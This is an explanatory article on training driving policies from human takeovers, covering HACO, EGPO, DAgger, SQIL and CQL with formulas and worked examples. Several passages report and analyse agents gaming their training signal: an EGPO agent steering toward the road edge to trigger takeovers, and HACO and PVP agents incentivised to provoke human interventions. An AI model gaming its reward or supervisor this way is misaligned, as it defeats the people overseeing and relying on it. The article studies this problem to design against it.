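# Learning to Drive from Human Takeovers Without a Reward Function: Proxy Values and Their Limits

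## Background: rewards, demonstrations and driving simulators

Learning from human takeovers is a way to train a computer to drive without first writing a formula for good driving. A neural network steers a simulated or real car while a person watches. When the network errs, the person takes over, drives briefly and hands back control. A learning algorithm converts the recorded corrections into numbers that represent how good each action was. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced the best-known version, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO). Its successor, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), dates from 2023, and *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Both methods borrow from the older approaches of reinforcement learning, in which an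 agent drives by trial and error and a reward formula scores it, and imitation learning, in which the agent copies recorded human driving.

### Values, and how an agent learns them

A reinforcement learning agent acts in short time steps, each a tenth of a second in most of the driving experiments described here. At each step it receives a state s (its own speed, the lane edges, the cars nearby) and chooses an action a, such as a steering angle and a brake pressure. The state then changes to s′, and the agent receives a reward r, a single number. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and here it is always a neural network. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a journey, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰,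 or about 37%, of its original value.

The Q value, or state-action value, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Nobody can look this number up, so the agent estimates it with a network and corrects the estimate from experience. Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes the correction one step at a time. It compares Q(s, a) with a target,

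r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state, and it moves the estimate a little way towards that target.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry, a crash gives a reward of −10, every other reward is zero, and γ is 0.9. At 10 metres and full speed no action can prevent the crash, so after a few crashes every Q value in that state settles near −10. At 30 metres the car can either brake safely or hold its speed and reach the 10-metre state. Holding speed brings no immediate penalty, but its target is 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, while the target for braking is 0. The penalty has spread from the crash back to the decision that caused it, without anyone having to label that decision as a mistake.

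A steering angle can take any value, so an agent cannot compare all its actions one by one to find the best. Actor-critic methods instead use two networks. The critic estimates Q values by TD learning. The actor is the policy, and it outputs one action for each state. The algorithm uses the critic to find which small change in that action would raise the Q value, such as braking slightly harder, and adjusts the actor's weights to shift its output in that direction. Repeating this over many thousands of recorded states moves the policy towards high-value actions. The actor's update uses only Q values, not the reward, so a critic that has learned its values from human corrections can train the policy in the same way.

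### A hand-written reward

MetaDrive, a driving simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, built for reinforcement learning research, has a fairly typical reward. In the version that Peng and colleagues print in their appendix, each time step earns the sum of four terms:

- progress along the route since the last step, in metres, with a weight of 1;
- current speed divided by the speed limit, with a weight of 0.1;
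- a collision term, equal to 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 5;
- a terminal term, which replaces the other three on the last step: +10 for reaching the destination, −5 for leaving the road.

The appendix puts a plus sign before the collision term, which would reward the agent for crashing; this was surely meant to be a minus sign. A metre of progress earns one point, so each time step of collision cancels the reward for five metres of progress. The HACO experiments used +20 for arrival instead of +10, and the MetaDrive paper left more careful reward design to future work.

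### Why such formulas go wrong

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the papers' authors. They devised eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
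|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a manner of driving, not an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | The reward ranks journeys differently from people | 7 of 9 score a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 accept more than a drunk 16–17-year-old causes |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies exploit the formula | No blatant case; one racing agent clung to the track's centre |
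| Missing attributes | The reward omits something that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers tune the reward until the agent behaves | 8 of the 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem set-up | 9 of 10 |

The most common fault is reward shaping, which means adding hints about how to drive, such as staying near the lane's centre, not changing lanes and steering straight. Each hint is sensible most of the time but wrong when a pedestrian steps into the road.

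For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared the total reward of a car that drives well and crashes halfway with that of a car that never leaves its parking space. The third asks how often trips must succeed before a reward favours driving over parking. If G stands for a journey's total reward, the break-even success rate p solves

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

If the totals are −5 for parking, 10 for success and −10 for a crash, driving scores higher on average than parking whenever the probability of success, p, is above 0.25. A car that crashes on nearly three trips in four therefore scores higher than one that stays parked. The same calculation was possible for nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager and still score higher than parking, based on the team's rough estimate of the teenager's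 crash rate. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

MetaDrive appeared too late for the audit, but its reward fails the same test. On a 300-metre route, a car that drives off the road halfway has earned about 150 points for progress and loses 5, while a parked car earns nothing. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, another driving simulator, is among the seven that rank the crash first. As Knox and colleagues transcribe it, a metre of progress earns 1 point and total collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts 0.00002, which is what the car earns by driving two hundredths of a millimetre. A crash also ended the episode, so the loss of further progress was what deterred the agent.

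Designers keep crash penalties light because an untrained agent crashes constantly, and too heavy a penalty teaches it to stay put. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a competent policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. They audited reward formulas and did not measure how the trained policies drove, so a policy may drive acceptably even if its reward, in principle, penalizes crashes too lightly. But the designers reached that result by tuning against the behaviour they saw, which gives little assurance about traffic they did not see.

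### Copying a driver, and how errors compound

Imitation learning does not use a reward formula. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, records a person driving and trains a network to output the action the person took in each recorded state. These are states that a competent driver reaches. When the network drives, a small steering error takes the car slightly outside them, where the next error is more likely and may be larger. This mismatch between the states used in training and those the network reaches while driving is called distribution shift.

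*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the clone can do than the human. Let ε be the chance per step that the clone departs from the human's action, measured on states the human visits, and let a journey last T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. The clone has T chances to make its first mistake, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too, so that mistake can add a penalty of up to T. The clone's total penalty therefore exceeds the human's by at most T²ε, and in some problems the excess does grow that fast.

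Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). It runs in rounds:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert supply the correct action for each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

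The best policy from the series then has an extra cost of about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from there on.

For a journey of 100 seconds, or 1,000 steps, with an error rate of one in 10,000, the cloning bound is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 bad steps, while DAgger's, with u = 1, is 0.1. Doubling the length of the journey raises the bounds to 400 and 0.2. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the cloning bound for the original journey is 1,000 bad steps, which guarantees nothing because the journey has only 1,000 steps.

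The linear bound depends on u, which stays small if the expert can recover from any slip within a few steps. Where one slip can ruin the rest of the trip, u grows with T and the advantage over cloning disappears. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks lack. The two values of ε may differ, because DAgger's policy has to fit a wider variety of states.

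Ross and colleagues tested cloning and DAgger by training a simple linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. Additional laps of expert driving did not help the clone, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. But in step 3 the expert has to name correct actions while something else controls the car, which is awkward for a person to do in real time. Methods based on takeovers let the human drive instead.

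The bounds above count whether the clone's action matches the human's, and a continuous steering angle almost never matches exactly. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) later proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that cloning error can instead grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the human's policy is smooth and the physical system damps small disturbances. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from expert recordings and outputs a smooth, deterministic policy, but not methods that keep a human involved during training. They also found that cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough, and that action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, reduced the error in their simulations.

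*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies the benefit of that remedy. Over H steps, error can compound as 2^H for an ordinary policy, but as roughly (k+1)^(H/k) for one that commits to k actions at once. For 100 steps and k = 10, these expressions are about 10³⁰ and 2.6 × 10¹⁰. A policy that acts on an older state but still chooses a new action at every step gets the same reduction. These are worst cases, and error probably compounds more slowly in ordinary driving.

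### The two simulators and their measures

MetaDrive assembles its maps from blocks: straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts and junctions. The generator picks a random block with random dimensions and rotates it to fit an open end of the existing road. If the new block crosses the existing road, the generator tries another, and after too many failures it removes the last block and continues from there. It can produce any number of maps, so researchers can hold some out for testing. In an early test by Li and colleagues, agents trained on a single map did much worse on new ones, and the gap narrowed as the number of training maps grew. The HACO and PVP experiments used 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. Other vehicles follow fixed driving rules, and cones, warning triangles or broken-down cars may block a lane.

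The agent in MetaDrive receives 240 distance measurements, similar to those from a lidar scanner, rather than a camera image. Each measurement gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres, and together they cover all directions around the car. The agent also receives the car's speed, heading, steering and distance from the road's edges, and the relative positions of the next checkpoints on its route.

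CARLA offers realistic graphics and a set of fixed, hand-made towns. In both papers, the agent saw a simplified view from above. Li and colleagues trained HACO in one town and tested it in another. Peng and colleagues trained and tested PVP in a single town, on routes with different starting points and lengths, so their CARLA results are weaker evidence of how well it drives on unfamiliar roads.

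Success rate is the share of test journeys on which the agent reaches its destination unaided. Safety cost measures crashes, and MetaDrive adds 1 for every time step in contact, so one long scrape can count several times. A crash does not end the journey in MetaDrive's safety task, so an agent can hit something and still succeed. The human driving that Peng and colleagues recorded in this task had a success rate of 97% and an average safety cost of 0.39 per journey.

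Plain cloning does very badly by these measures. For the HACO comparison, Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of human driving in MetaDrive, 36,000 steps with a 98% success rate, and the cloned policy succeeded on 1% of test journeys. Peng and colleagues' cloned policy, trained on their 30,000 steps, succeeded on 7%. An hour of driving is a small dataset, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from compounding error and how much from too few examples.

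## Before 2022: from copying drivers to learning from takeovers

Takeover methods grew out of DAgger, in which an expert labels the driving of the novice, the policy being trained. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups instead let the expert take over driving where the novice was failing. Meanwhile, other researchers found ways to turn demonstrations into Q values. Expert Guided Policy Optimization, the direct predecessor of HACO, combined both approaches in 2021.

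### Who decides on a takeover

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, left the decision to a second neural network. In their method, SafeDAgger, this "safety policy" predicts whether the novice's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert drives. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, the permitted gap was 0.05. Only the states that the safety policy flags join the training data, together with the expert's actions. The novice, π, then minimises its average squared difference from the expert, π*, over all N states collected so far:

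(1/N) · Σ ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖².

The expert was a hand-coded program in TORCS, a racing simulator, and it knew the exact positions of the other cars. After an initial round of cloning, the safety policy handed control to this program 7% of the time on empty test tracks and 11% in traffic. Three rounds later, the novice drove the three test tracks perfectly by itself. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly on the same number of training examples, drawn at random from a much larger recording, so the choice of examples mattered. But the safety policy detects disagreement between the novice and the expert, which isn't always dangerous. Two good drivers may pass an obstacle on different sides, and SafeDAgger would treat that as a reason to take over.

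Frequent handovers at a network's discretion are also hard on a human expert. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) proposed Human-Gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), which lets the human decide when to take over. The human takes control when the car seems unsafe, drives without interruption until it is safe again, and hands control back. The algorithm adds only this driving to an initial set of ordinary demonstrations and retrains the novice by behaviour cloning. It therefore depends on the human recognising danger in time.

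In the test task, a car had to weave between stationary vehicles about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 recorded steps of human driving and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. Kelly and colleagues ran the experiment in simulation and in a real car with computer-generated obstacles. In the real car, the HG-DAgger policy never crashed or left the road. The DAgger policy crashed once and left the road once, while the cloned policy crashed once and left the road six times. Judging by the published rates, the DAgger and cloned policies each drove only about a kilometre, so a difference of one crash means little, as Kelly and colleagues caution.

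They also used the timing of takeovers to set a danger threshold. Their novice consisted of several networks, and the spread of their outputs measured its uncertainty. The threshold was the average uncertainty at the moment of takeover, calculated over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy crashed 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it.

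### What the rest of the drive is worth

A novice that sees mostly recoveries may learn how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proved that a policy can reproduce the human's recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL, 2020), uses the whole recording. It assumes that the human takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough, and not before. EIL therefore treats the novice's steps well before a takeover as good enough, its last steps before the takeover as bad, and the human's steps as examples to copy.

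EIL learns a score Q(s, a) for each action. Here the score is a cost, so lower is better, and the agent picks the action with the lowest score. Each kind of step has its own penalty:

- good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B);
- bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a));
- human: the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all alternative actions a′.

The threshold B is fixed at 0. The penalties push the values of good-enough actions below B and those of bad actions above it, and they give the human's action a lower value than every alternative. The total loss is the sum of these penalties, with an adjustable weight on the human steps.

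EIL already learns values from takeovers without a reward. But it does not use TD learning, so the score of one state is not linked to the score of the next, and the designer has to choose how many steps before a takeover to blame for it. Spencer and colleagues chose 15. Comparing an action with every alternative also requires a finite list of actions, in their case 64 short manoeuvres.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car learning a right turn. EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the human, before it reliably avoided collisions. HG-DAgger needed only 560 steps, 223 of them human, but its final policy weaved from side to side. On a measure of jerky steering it scored 0.0217, against 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. In simulation, with a program as the expert, EIL learned from the fewest samples. They also varied how readily that program took over.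 When it took over too readily, the novice didn't visit varied enough states. When it took over too rarely, the novice got too little correction, and learning was fastest in between. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) later explicitly modeled when people intervene, and their method also learns from the moments when people do not.

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) keeps both kinds of driving too, but copies all of it. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, developed it for a simulated robot arm, which a person watched in a web browser and could take over by holding down a button on a smartphone. Each training batch draws half its steps from the human's data (H) and half from the robot's (R), and the policy minimises

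‖π(s_H) − a_H‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖².

If the human controlled 100 steps out of 1,000, each human step weighs nine times as much as a robot step. The robot term keeps the new policy close to the old one, so the robot still reaches the states for which it has human corrections. But this term also teaches the robot to repeat the actions that led to a takeover, which EIL would mark as bad.

On a task of threading a rod through a ring, IWR succeeded 87% of the time and HG-DAgger 75%. Without the equal weighting, IWR also fell to 75%, and a policy trained on the same amount of human data in the form of complete demonstrations reached 77%. On a coffee-machine task with three human operators, IWR reached 88%, HG-DAgger 70% and complete demonstrations 65%. These figures are for the best saved version of each policy, which inflates every method's results. Mandlekar and colleagues chose tasks in which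 success depends on a few precise movements, and they note that keeping a car on the road tolerates much more error. IWR's advantage may therefore be smaller in driving.

### Values from demonstrations

Cloning and its DAgger variants teach an agent which action to copy, not where that action leads. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, brought consequences back with an artificial reward: 1 for every step in the expert's demonstrations and 0 for every step the agent takes itself. Their method, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), then runs TD learning on both sets of data. It minimises

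δ²(D_demo, 1) + λ · δ²(D_agent, 0),

where δ²(D, r) is the average over dataset D of

[Q(s, a) − (r + γ · log Σ exp Q(s′, a′))]².

The sum runs over all possible next actions a′, and its logarithm is a smoothed version of the maximum in the ordinary TD target. Usually λ = 1, which gives the two datasets equal weight.

For example, if γ = 0.9 and we ignore the smoothing and the agent's own zero-reward data, following the demonstrated path forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If the car is on the grass, a manoeuvre that rejoins the path after three steps has a value of 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, while continuing across the grass has a value of 0. The agent therefore learns to return to the road even if no demonstration contains a recovery.

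Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game by starting the agent at right angles to the track, which the demonstrations never did. SQIL scored 375 points on average, compared with 480 for the expert and −45 for a cloned policy. From the normal start, SQIL and the cloned policy both scored about 700. SQIL had practised from the sideways start during training, so the experiment shows that it can make up for missing demonstrations but doesn't test how it handles a situation it has never met. In a lunar-landing game with a similar change of start, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time at its best. Setting γ to 0, which stops values from spreading between states, cut success to 41%. Removing the agent's own experience instead cut it to 12%.

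SQIL assumes that the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s, a), and that the agent can practise freely, which for a car means crashing. Its reward labels also become less accurate as training proceeds, because the agent's own good driving is labelled 0 too. Sampling equally from the demonstrations and the agent's own experience keeps the average reward for expert-like driving at one half or more, and Reddy and colleagues found no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled.

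Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is for the opposite situation, in which the agent has a fixed recording and cannot practise at all. Its critic must estimate values for actions that the recording may not contain. If it happens to overrate accelerating through a red light, the actor will choose that action, and no trial will ever correct the mistake. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a penalty to the usual TD loss:

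α · (E[Q(s, a_policy)] − E[Q(s, a_data)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a_data) − y)²].

E is the average over the recording, a_data is the recorded action, a_policy is an action the current policy would choose in the same state, and y is the TD target, r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where the policy also chooses a′. Minimising the first part lowers the value of the policy's choice and raises that of the recorded action. If the two actions are the same, the terms cancel, so this part lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but that are missing from the data. The second part keeps the values consistent with the recorded rewards.

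Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. The proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data for each recorded state. The method also needs a reward for every recorded step, and its estimates can be too low. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this underestimation by learning from several consecutive steps at a time.

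When CQL was trained on human demonstrations of four simulated robot-hand tasks, the better of two versions beat cloning on every task but scored above 10 on only one, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. On that task, manipulating a pen, it scored 56 and cloning scored 34. CQL's penalty is the part that is useful for learning from takeovers. Even with no reward, the penalty ranks the expert's action above the agent's, and HACO builds its proxy values on this ranking.

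### A takeover as the end of the episode

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), a deep reinforcement learning agent drove a real car for the first time. The project came from Wayve, a British self-driving company, and the agent learned to keep a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The agent received images from a single camera, together with the car's speed and steering angle, and set a steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was the car's forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over and the episode ended, so the total reward was the distance covered without help.

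The safety driver steered only to bring the car back to the centre of the lane while the on-board computer updated the networks, and this steering was not used as training data. Kendall and colleagues recognised that a takeover does not always mean the agent has made a mistake, and they let the driver cancel an episode that had ended for another reason, such as another motorist wanting to use the road.

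They first tuned the algorithm, a standard actor-critic method, in a simulator, where it learned to follow a lane within 10 episodes. Ending episodes before the car was in serious trouble produced a better policy. The real car also needed only a handful of episodes. A second network that compressed the camera images made its learning much faster, although it had made little difference in simulation.

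This was a simple task on one short road. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward 20 steps ahead was worth only 12% as much as an immediate one, and the agent planned a very short distance ahead. Kendall and colleagues also noted that an agent rewarded for distance driven without a takeover may exploit the reward by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that a year later Wayve used behaviour cloning for driving in cities.

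Hug-DRL (human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning), which Wu, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, learned from the human's actions during a takeover. In a driving simulator, the human's action replaced the agent's and went into the training data. The critic still learned from a hand-written reward, but the actor's loss also pulled the policy towards the human's actions. Forty people took part in the experiments, and their guidance sped up learning. Because Hug-DRL used both the reward and the human's actions, the reward could still conflict with the human's judgement of good driving.

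### A trained policy as the guardian

Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) combined takeovers with the CQL penalty. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, replaced the human supervisor with a "guardian": an expert policy and a switch. They trained the expert beforehand with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a hand-written reward, doubled crash costs and extra penalties for dangerous actions. EGPO then works as follows:

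1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The switch checks how likely the expert would be to choose that action. If the probability is at least η, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the expert acts, and the step counts as a takeover.
3. The critic learns from all steps by TD learning. On takeover steps, the CQL penalty also raises the value of the expert's action and lowers that of the agent's.
4. A second critic estimates how many takeovers lie ahead, and the actor learns to seek reward while keeping that number below a limit C.

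The limit is necessary because the agent collects reward even while the expert is driving. An agent that constantly provokes takeovers can therefore score well without learning to drive. EGPO enforces the limit by subtracting a weighted count of expected takeovers from the actor's objective. A controller raises the weight when takeovers exceed C and lowers it when they become rare.

Peng and colleagues trained EGPO on 100 MetaDrive maps for about 200,000 steps and tested it without the guardian on 50 others. The imitation methods and CQL learned from 250,000 steps of the expert's driving. The results are averages over five training runs:

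| Method | Success rate | Safety cost per journey |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO without the CQL penalty | 80% | 0.43 |
| EGPO without the environment's reward | 79% | 0.43 |
| EGPO with takeovers triggered by distance rules | 57% | 0.91 |
| EGPO without the takeover limit | 0% | 1.00 |
| CQL | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning with a cost limit, no guardian | 65% | 2.21 |
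| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

The takeover limit was essential because without it, the agent learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road, where the guardian would take over. The reward and the CQL penalty mattered much less. Removing either lowered performance by 5 or 6 percentage points, about as much as the results varied between training runs, so it is unclear whether either drop was real. The cloned policy had the fewest crashes partly because it was slow, averaging 15 km/h compared with 28 km/h for EGPO. Its 57% success rate is far above what cloning achieved with human data in the later MetaDrive experiments. More data probably explains part of that gap, and a neural network may also be easier to copy than a person.

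The 79% result without a reward suggested that takeovers alone could teach an agent to drive, although the guardian itself had learned from a carefully designed reward. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) points out that EGPO needs an expert that already performs well on the target task. When Peng and colleagues substituted experts with success rates of 60% and 30%, the agent crashed more during training and drove worse afterward.

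They also proved a limit on the danger during training. If the expert acts unsafely with probability at most ε per step, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most

ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where K measures how wide a range of actions the switch accepts. The corresponding bound for the expert driving alone is ε/(1 − γ). At η = 0.05, the bound with a learning agent is at least 21 times as high, so it guarantees little in practice, even though crashes in the actual training runs were close to zero.

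In a preliminary experiment, a staff member supervised the agent in place of the guardian on a single map. The agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, while reinforcement learning with a cost limit needed 185,000 steps for a similar result. The experiment showed that a human could do the guardian's job, but one person on one map is limited evidence.

HACO, the 2022 successor, made the human supervisor standard. It dropped the pre-trained expert, the probability switch, the environment's reward, and the fixed takeover limit with its controller. It still ranked the expert's action above the agent's, in the style of CQL, and used a separate critic to discourage takeovers.

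## 2022: proxy values from takeovers and the first tests

HACO trains an agent from scratch while a person at a steering wheel supervises throughout. The algorithm learns from the human's driving during takeovers, the actions the agent was about to take at those moments, and the stretches on which the human let the agent drive. It receives no reward, crash signal or recordings of earlier driving.

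### One step of shared control

Li and colleagues describe HACO as a loop that repeats at every time step:

1. The agent draws an action a_n from its policy.
2. The human watches the road and decides whether to take over. The indicator I(s, a_n) is 1 if the human is in control and 0 otherwise.
3. The simulator executes the human's action a_h if I = 1, and the agent's action a_n if I = 0.
4. On the first step of a takeover, the algorithm charges the agent an "intervention cost". On every other step the cost is 0.
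5. The algorithm stores the state, the agent's action, the indicator, the next state and, during a takeover, the human's action.
6. It draws a random batch of 1,024 stored steps and uses them to update the critics and the actor.

The agent keeps proposing actions during a takeover, but the car does not execute them. Each takeover step therefore gives two actions for the same state, one the human chose and one the human overrode. Updates begin after 100 steps, or about ten seconds of driving.

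The car follows a mixture of two policies:

π_b(a | s) = π_n(a | s) · (1 − I(s, a)) + π_h(a | s) · G(s).

Here π_n is the agent's policy, π_h is the human's, and G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the human rejects. Suppose the car is approaching a queue, and the agent proposes accelerating with probability 0.7 and braking with probability 0.3. The human rejects acceleration, so G is 0.7. After taking over, the human brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1. The car therefore brakes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, swerves with probability 0.07 and never accelerates.

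The human takes over in situations the agent itself has driven into, so the corrections reduce the distribution shift that makes cloned policies fail. However, all the data come from driving with a human ready to take over, and the policy is meant to drive alone.

### Turning takeovers into values

HACO's main critic learns the proxy value Q(s, a) by minimising a loss with two parts. One part is the penalty from conservative Q-learning, applied only to takeover steps:

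I(s, a_n) · (Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)).

Minimising this loss lowers the value of the action the human overrode and raises the value of the action the human took instead. This ranks the two actions but does not measure how good either one is.

The other part is a TD loss without a reward, applied to all steps:

[Q(s, â) − y]², with y = γ · E[Q(s′, a′) − α · log π_n(a′ | s′)].

The action â is the one the car executed, and a′ is an action the agent's current policy would choose in the next state. Without a reward, TD learning can only spread values that the ranking part has created, apart from the logarithm's contribution. In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, the agent learned to brake because a crash carried a 10-point penalty. Under HACO, the human brakes at 30 metres, no crash happens, and the critic learns from the override that braking there is better than holding speed.

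The logarithm comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The quantity −log π_n is larger for actions that the policy rarely chooses, so this term favours policies with varied actions, and α sets the term's strength. Li and colleagues included it because TD learning has little value to propagate to earlier states when the agent seldom reaches the states where the human has given corrections.

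A short calculation shows what the two parts do together. Treat the target y as fixed, as TD learning does, and consider a takeover step, where the executed action is the human's. The loss for that step is

(Q(s, a_h) − y)² + Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h).

For the human's action, the loss is smallest when Q(s, a_h) = y + ½, which is also the solution of an ordinary TD loss with a reward of ½. The ranking part of the loss therefore acts as a hidden reward of ½ for every step the human drives. The appendix to the HACO paper also lists a "temperature" of 10 for this part. If that number multiplies the ranking part, as a similar setting did in Expert Guided Policy Optimization, the hidden reward is 5.

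The overridden action's value has no such resting point, because the car never executed that action and so no TD target applies to it. The loss pushes the value down with constant force each time the step comes up in a batch, and only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values limits the fall. PVP later gave both actions fixed target values.

### Why the agent would provoke takeovers

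An actor that maximised this Q value alone would learn to get into trouble. Suppose a takeover lasts 30 steps and the agent's policy has since learned to choose the human's actions in those states. With a hidden reward of ½ per step, and ignoring the entropy term, the first step of the takeover has a value of

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁹) ≈ 13.

TD learning passes this value back to the driving before the takeover. One second before the takeover, the agent's action still has a value of about 11.8. On a stretch of road where the human never needs to take over, the same calculation gives 0. Drifting towards the edge of the road therefore gets a higher value than staying in the lane, because the drift leads to a highly valued takeover.

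The ranking part does not prevent this. It lowers the value of the action that the human overrode, but that is usually the last in a series of bad actions. The human allowed the earlier ones, so HACO treats them as ordinary driving, and the value of the rescue propagates back to them.

An explicit reward creates the same incentive. In work on PVP, Peng and colleagues considered giving a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for overridden ones. TD learning can't use the −1 because it needs the next state, which is unknown for an overridden action, and carrying out the action to find out would be dangerous. In a preliminary experiment with only the +1, the policy learned nothing, however much the human helped. The agent could collect the reward at every step by misbehaving constantly, which kept the human in control.

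### The intervention cost

HACO counters this incentive with a second critic, the intervention value Q_int. It estimates the total discounted intervention cost that lies ahead, and its TD target is

C(s, a_n) + γ · E[Q_int(s′, a′)].

The actor then maximises

E[Q(s, a_n) − α · log π_n(a_n | s) − Q_int(s, a_n)].

The policy should choose actions with a high proxy value, keep its choices varied and avoid takeovers. TD learning spreads the penalty for a takeover back to earlier actions, just as it does the value of a rescue. If a takeover carries a penalty of 2 points, an action one second earlier gets a penalty of about 1.8.

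Li and colleagues subtract Q_int with a fixed weight of 1, and HACO's formulas don't guarantee that the cost will outweigh the incentive. In the example above, the hidden reward for one takeover adds up to 13 points, while its cost can't exceed 2. This arithmetic leaves out how the network generalises from one state or action to another, so whether the cost is large enough has to be tested experimentally.

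The size of the cost depends on the angle between the two actions:

C(s, a_n) = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ · ‖a_h‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two actions point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An action can be written as (steering, acceleration), where each number runs from −1 to 1, positive steering is to the left and negative acceleration is braking. Some examples:

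| Agent's action | Human's action | Cosine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5): accelerate | (0, −1): brake fully | −1 | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.4): accelerate and steer left | (−0.3, 0.4): accelerate and steer right | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| (0, −0.1): brake lightly | (0, −1): brake fully | 1 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0): steer very slightly left | (−0.01, 0): steer very slightly right | −1 | 2 |

For the second pair, the dot product a_n · a_h is 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.07. Each action has length 0.5, so the cosine similarity is 0.07/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.28.

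The formula ignores how hard either driver steers or brakes. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the agent barely brakes, the human has to take over, yet the agent receives no penalty. Two steering movements too small to notice can receive the maximum penalty. If either action is exactly zero, the formula is undefined. The proxy value partly makes up for the light braking, because the ranking part still places full braking above light braking in that state. But the intervention value does not discourage the agent from getting into such situations.

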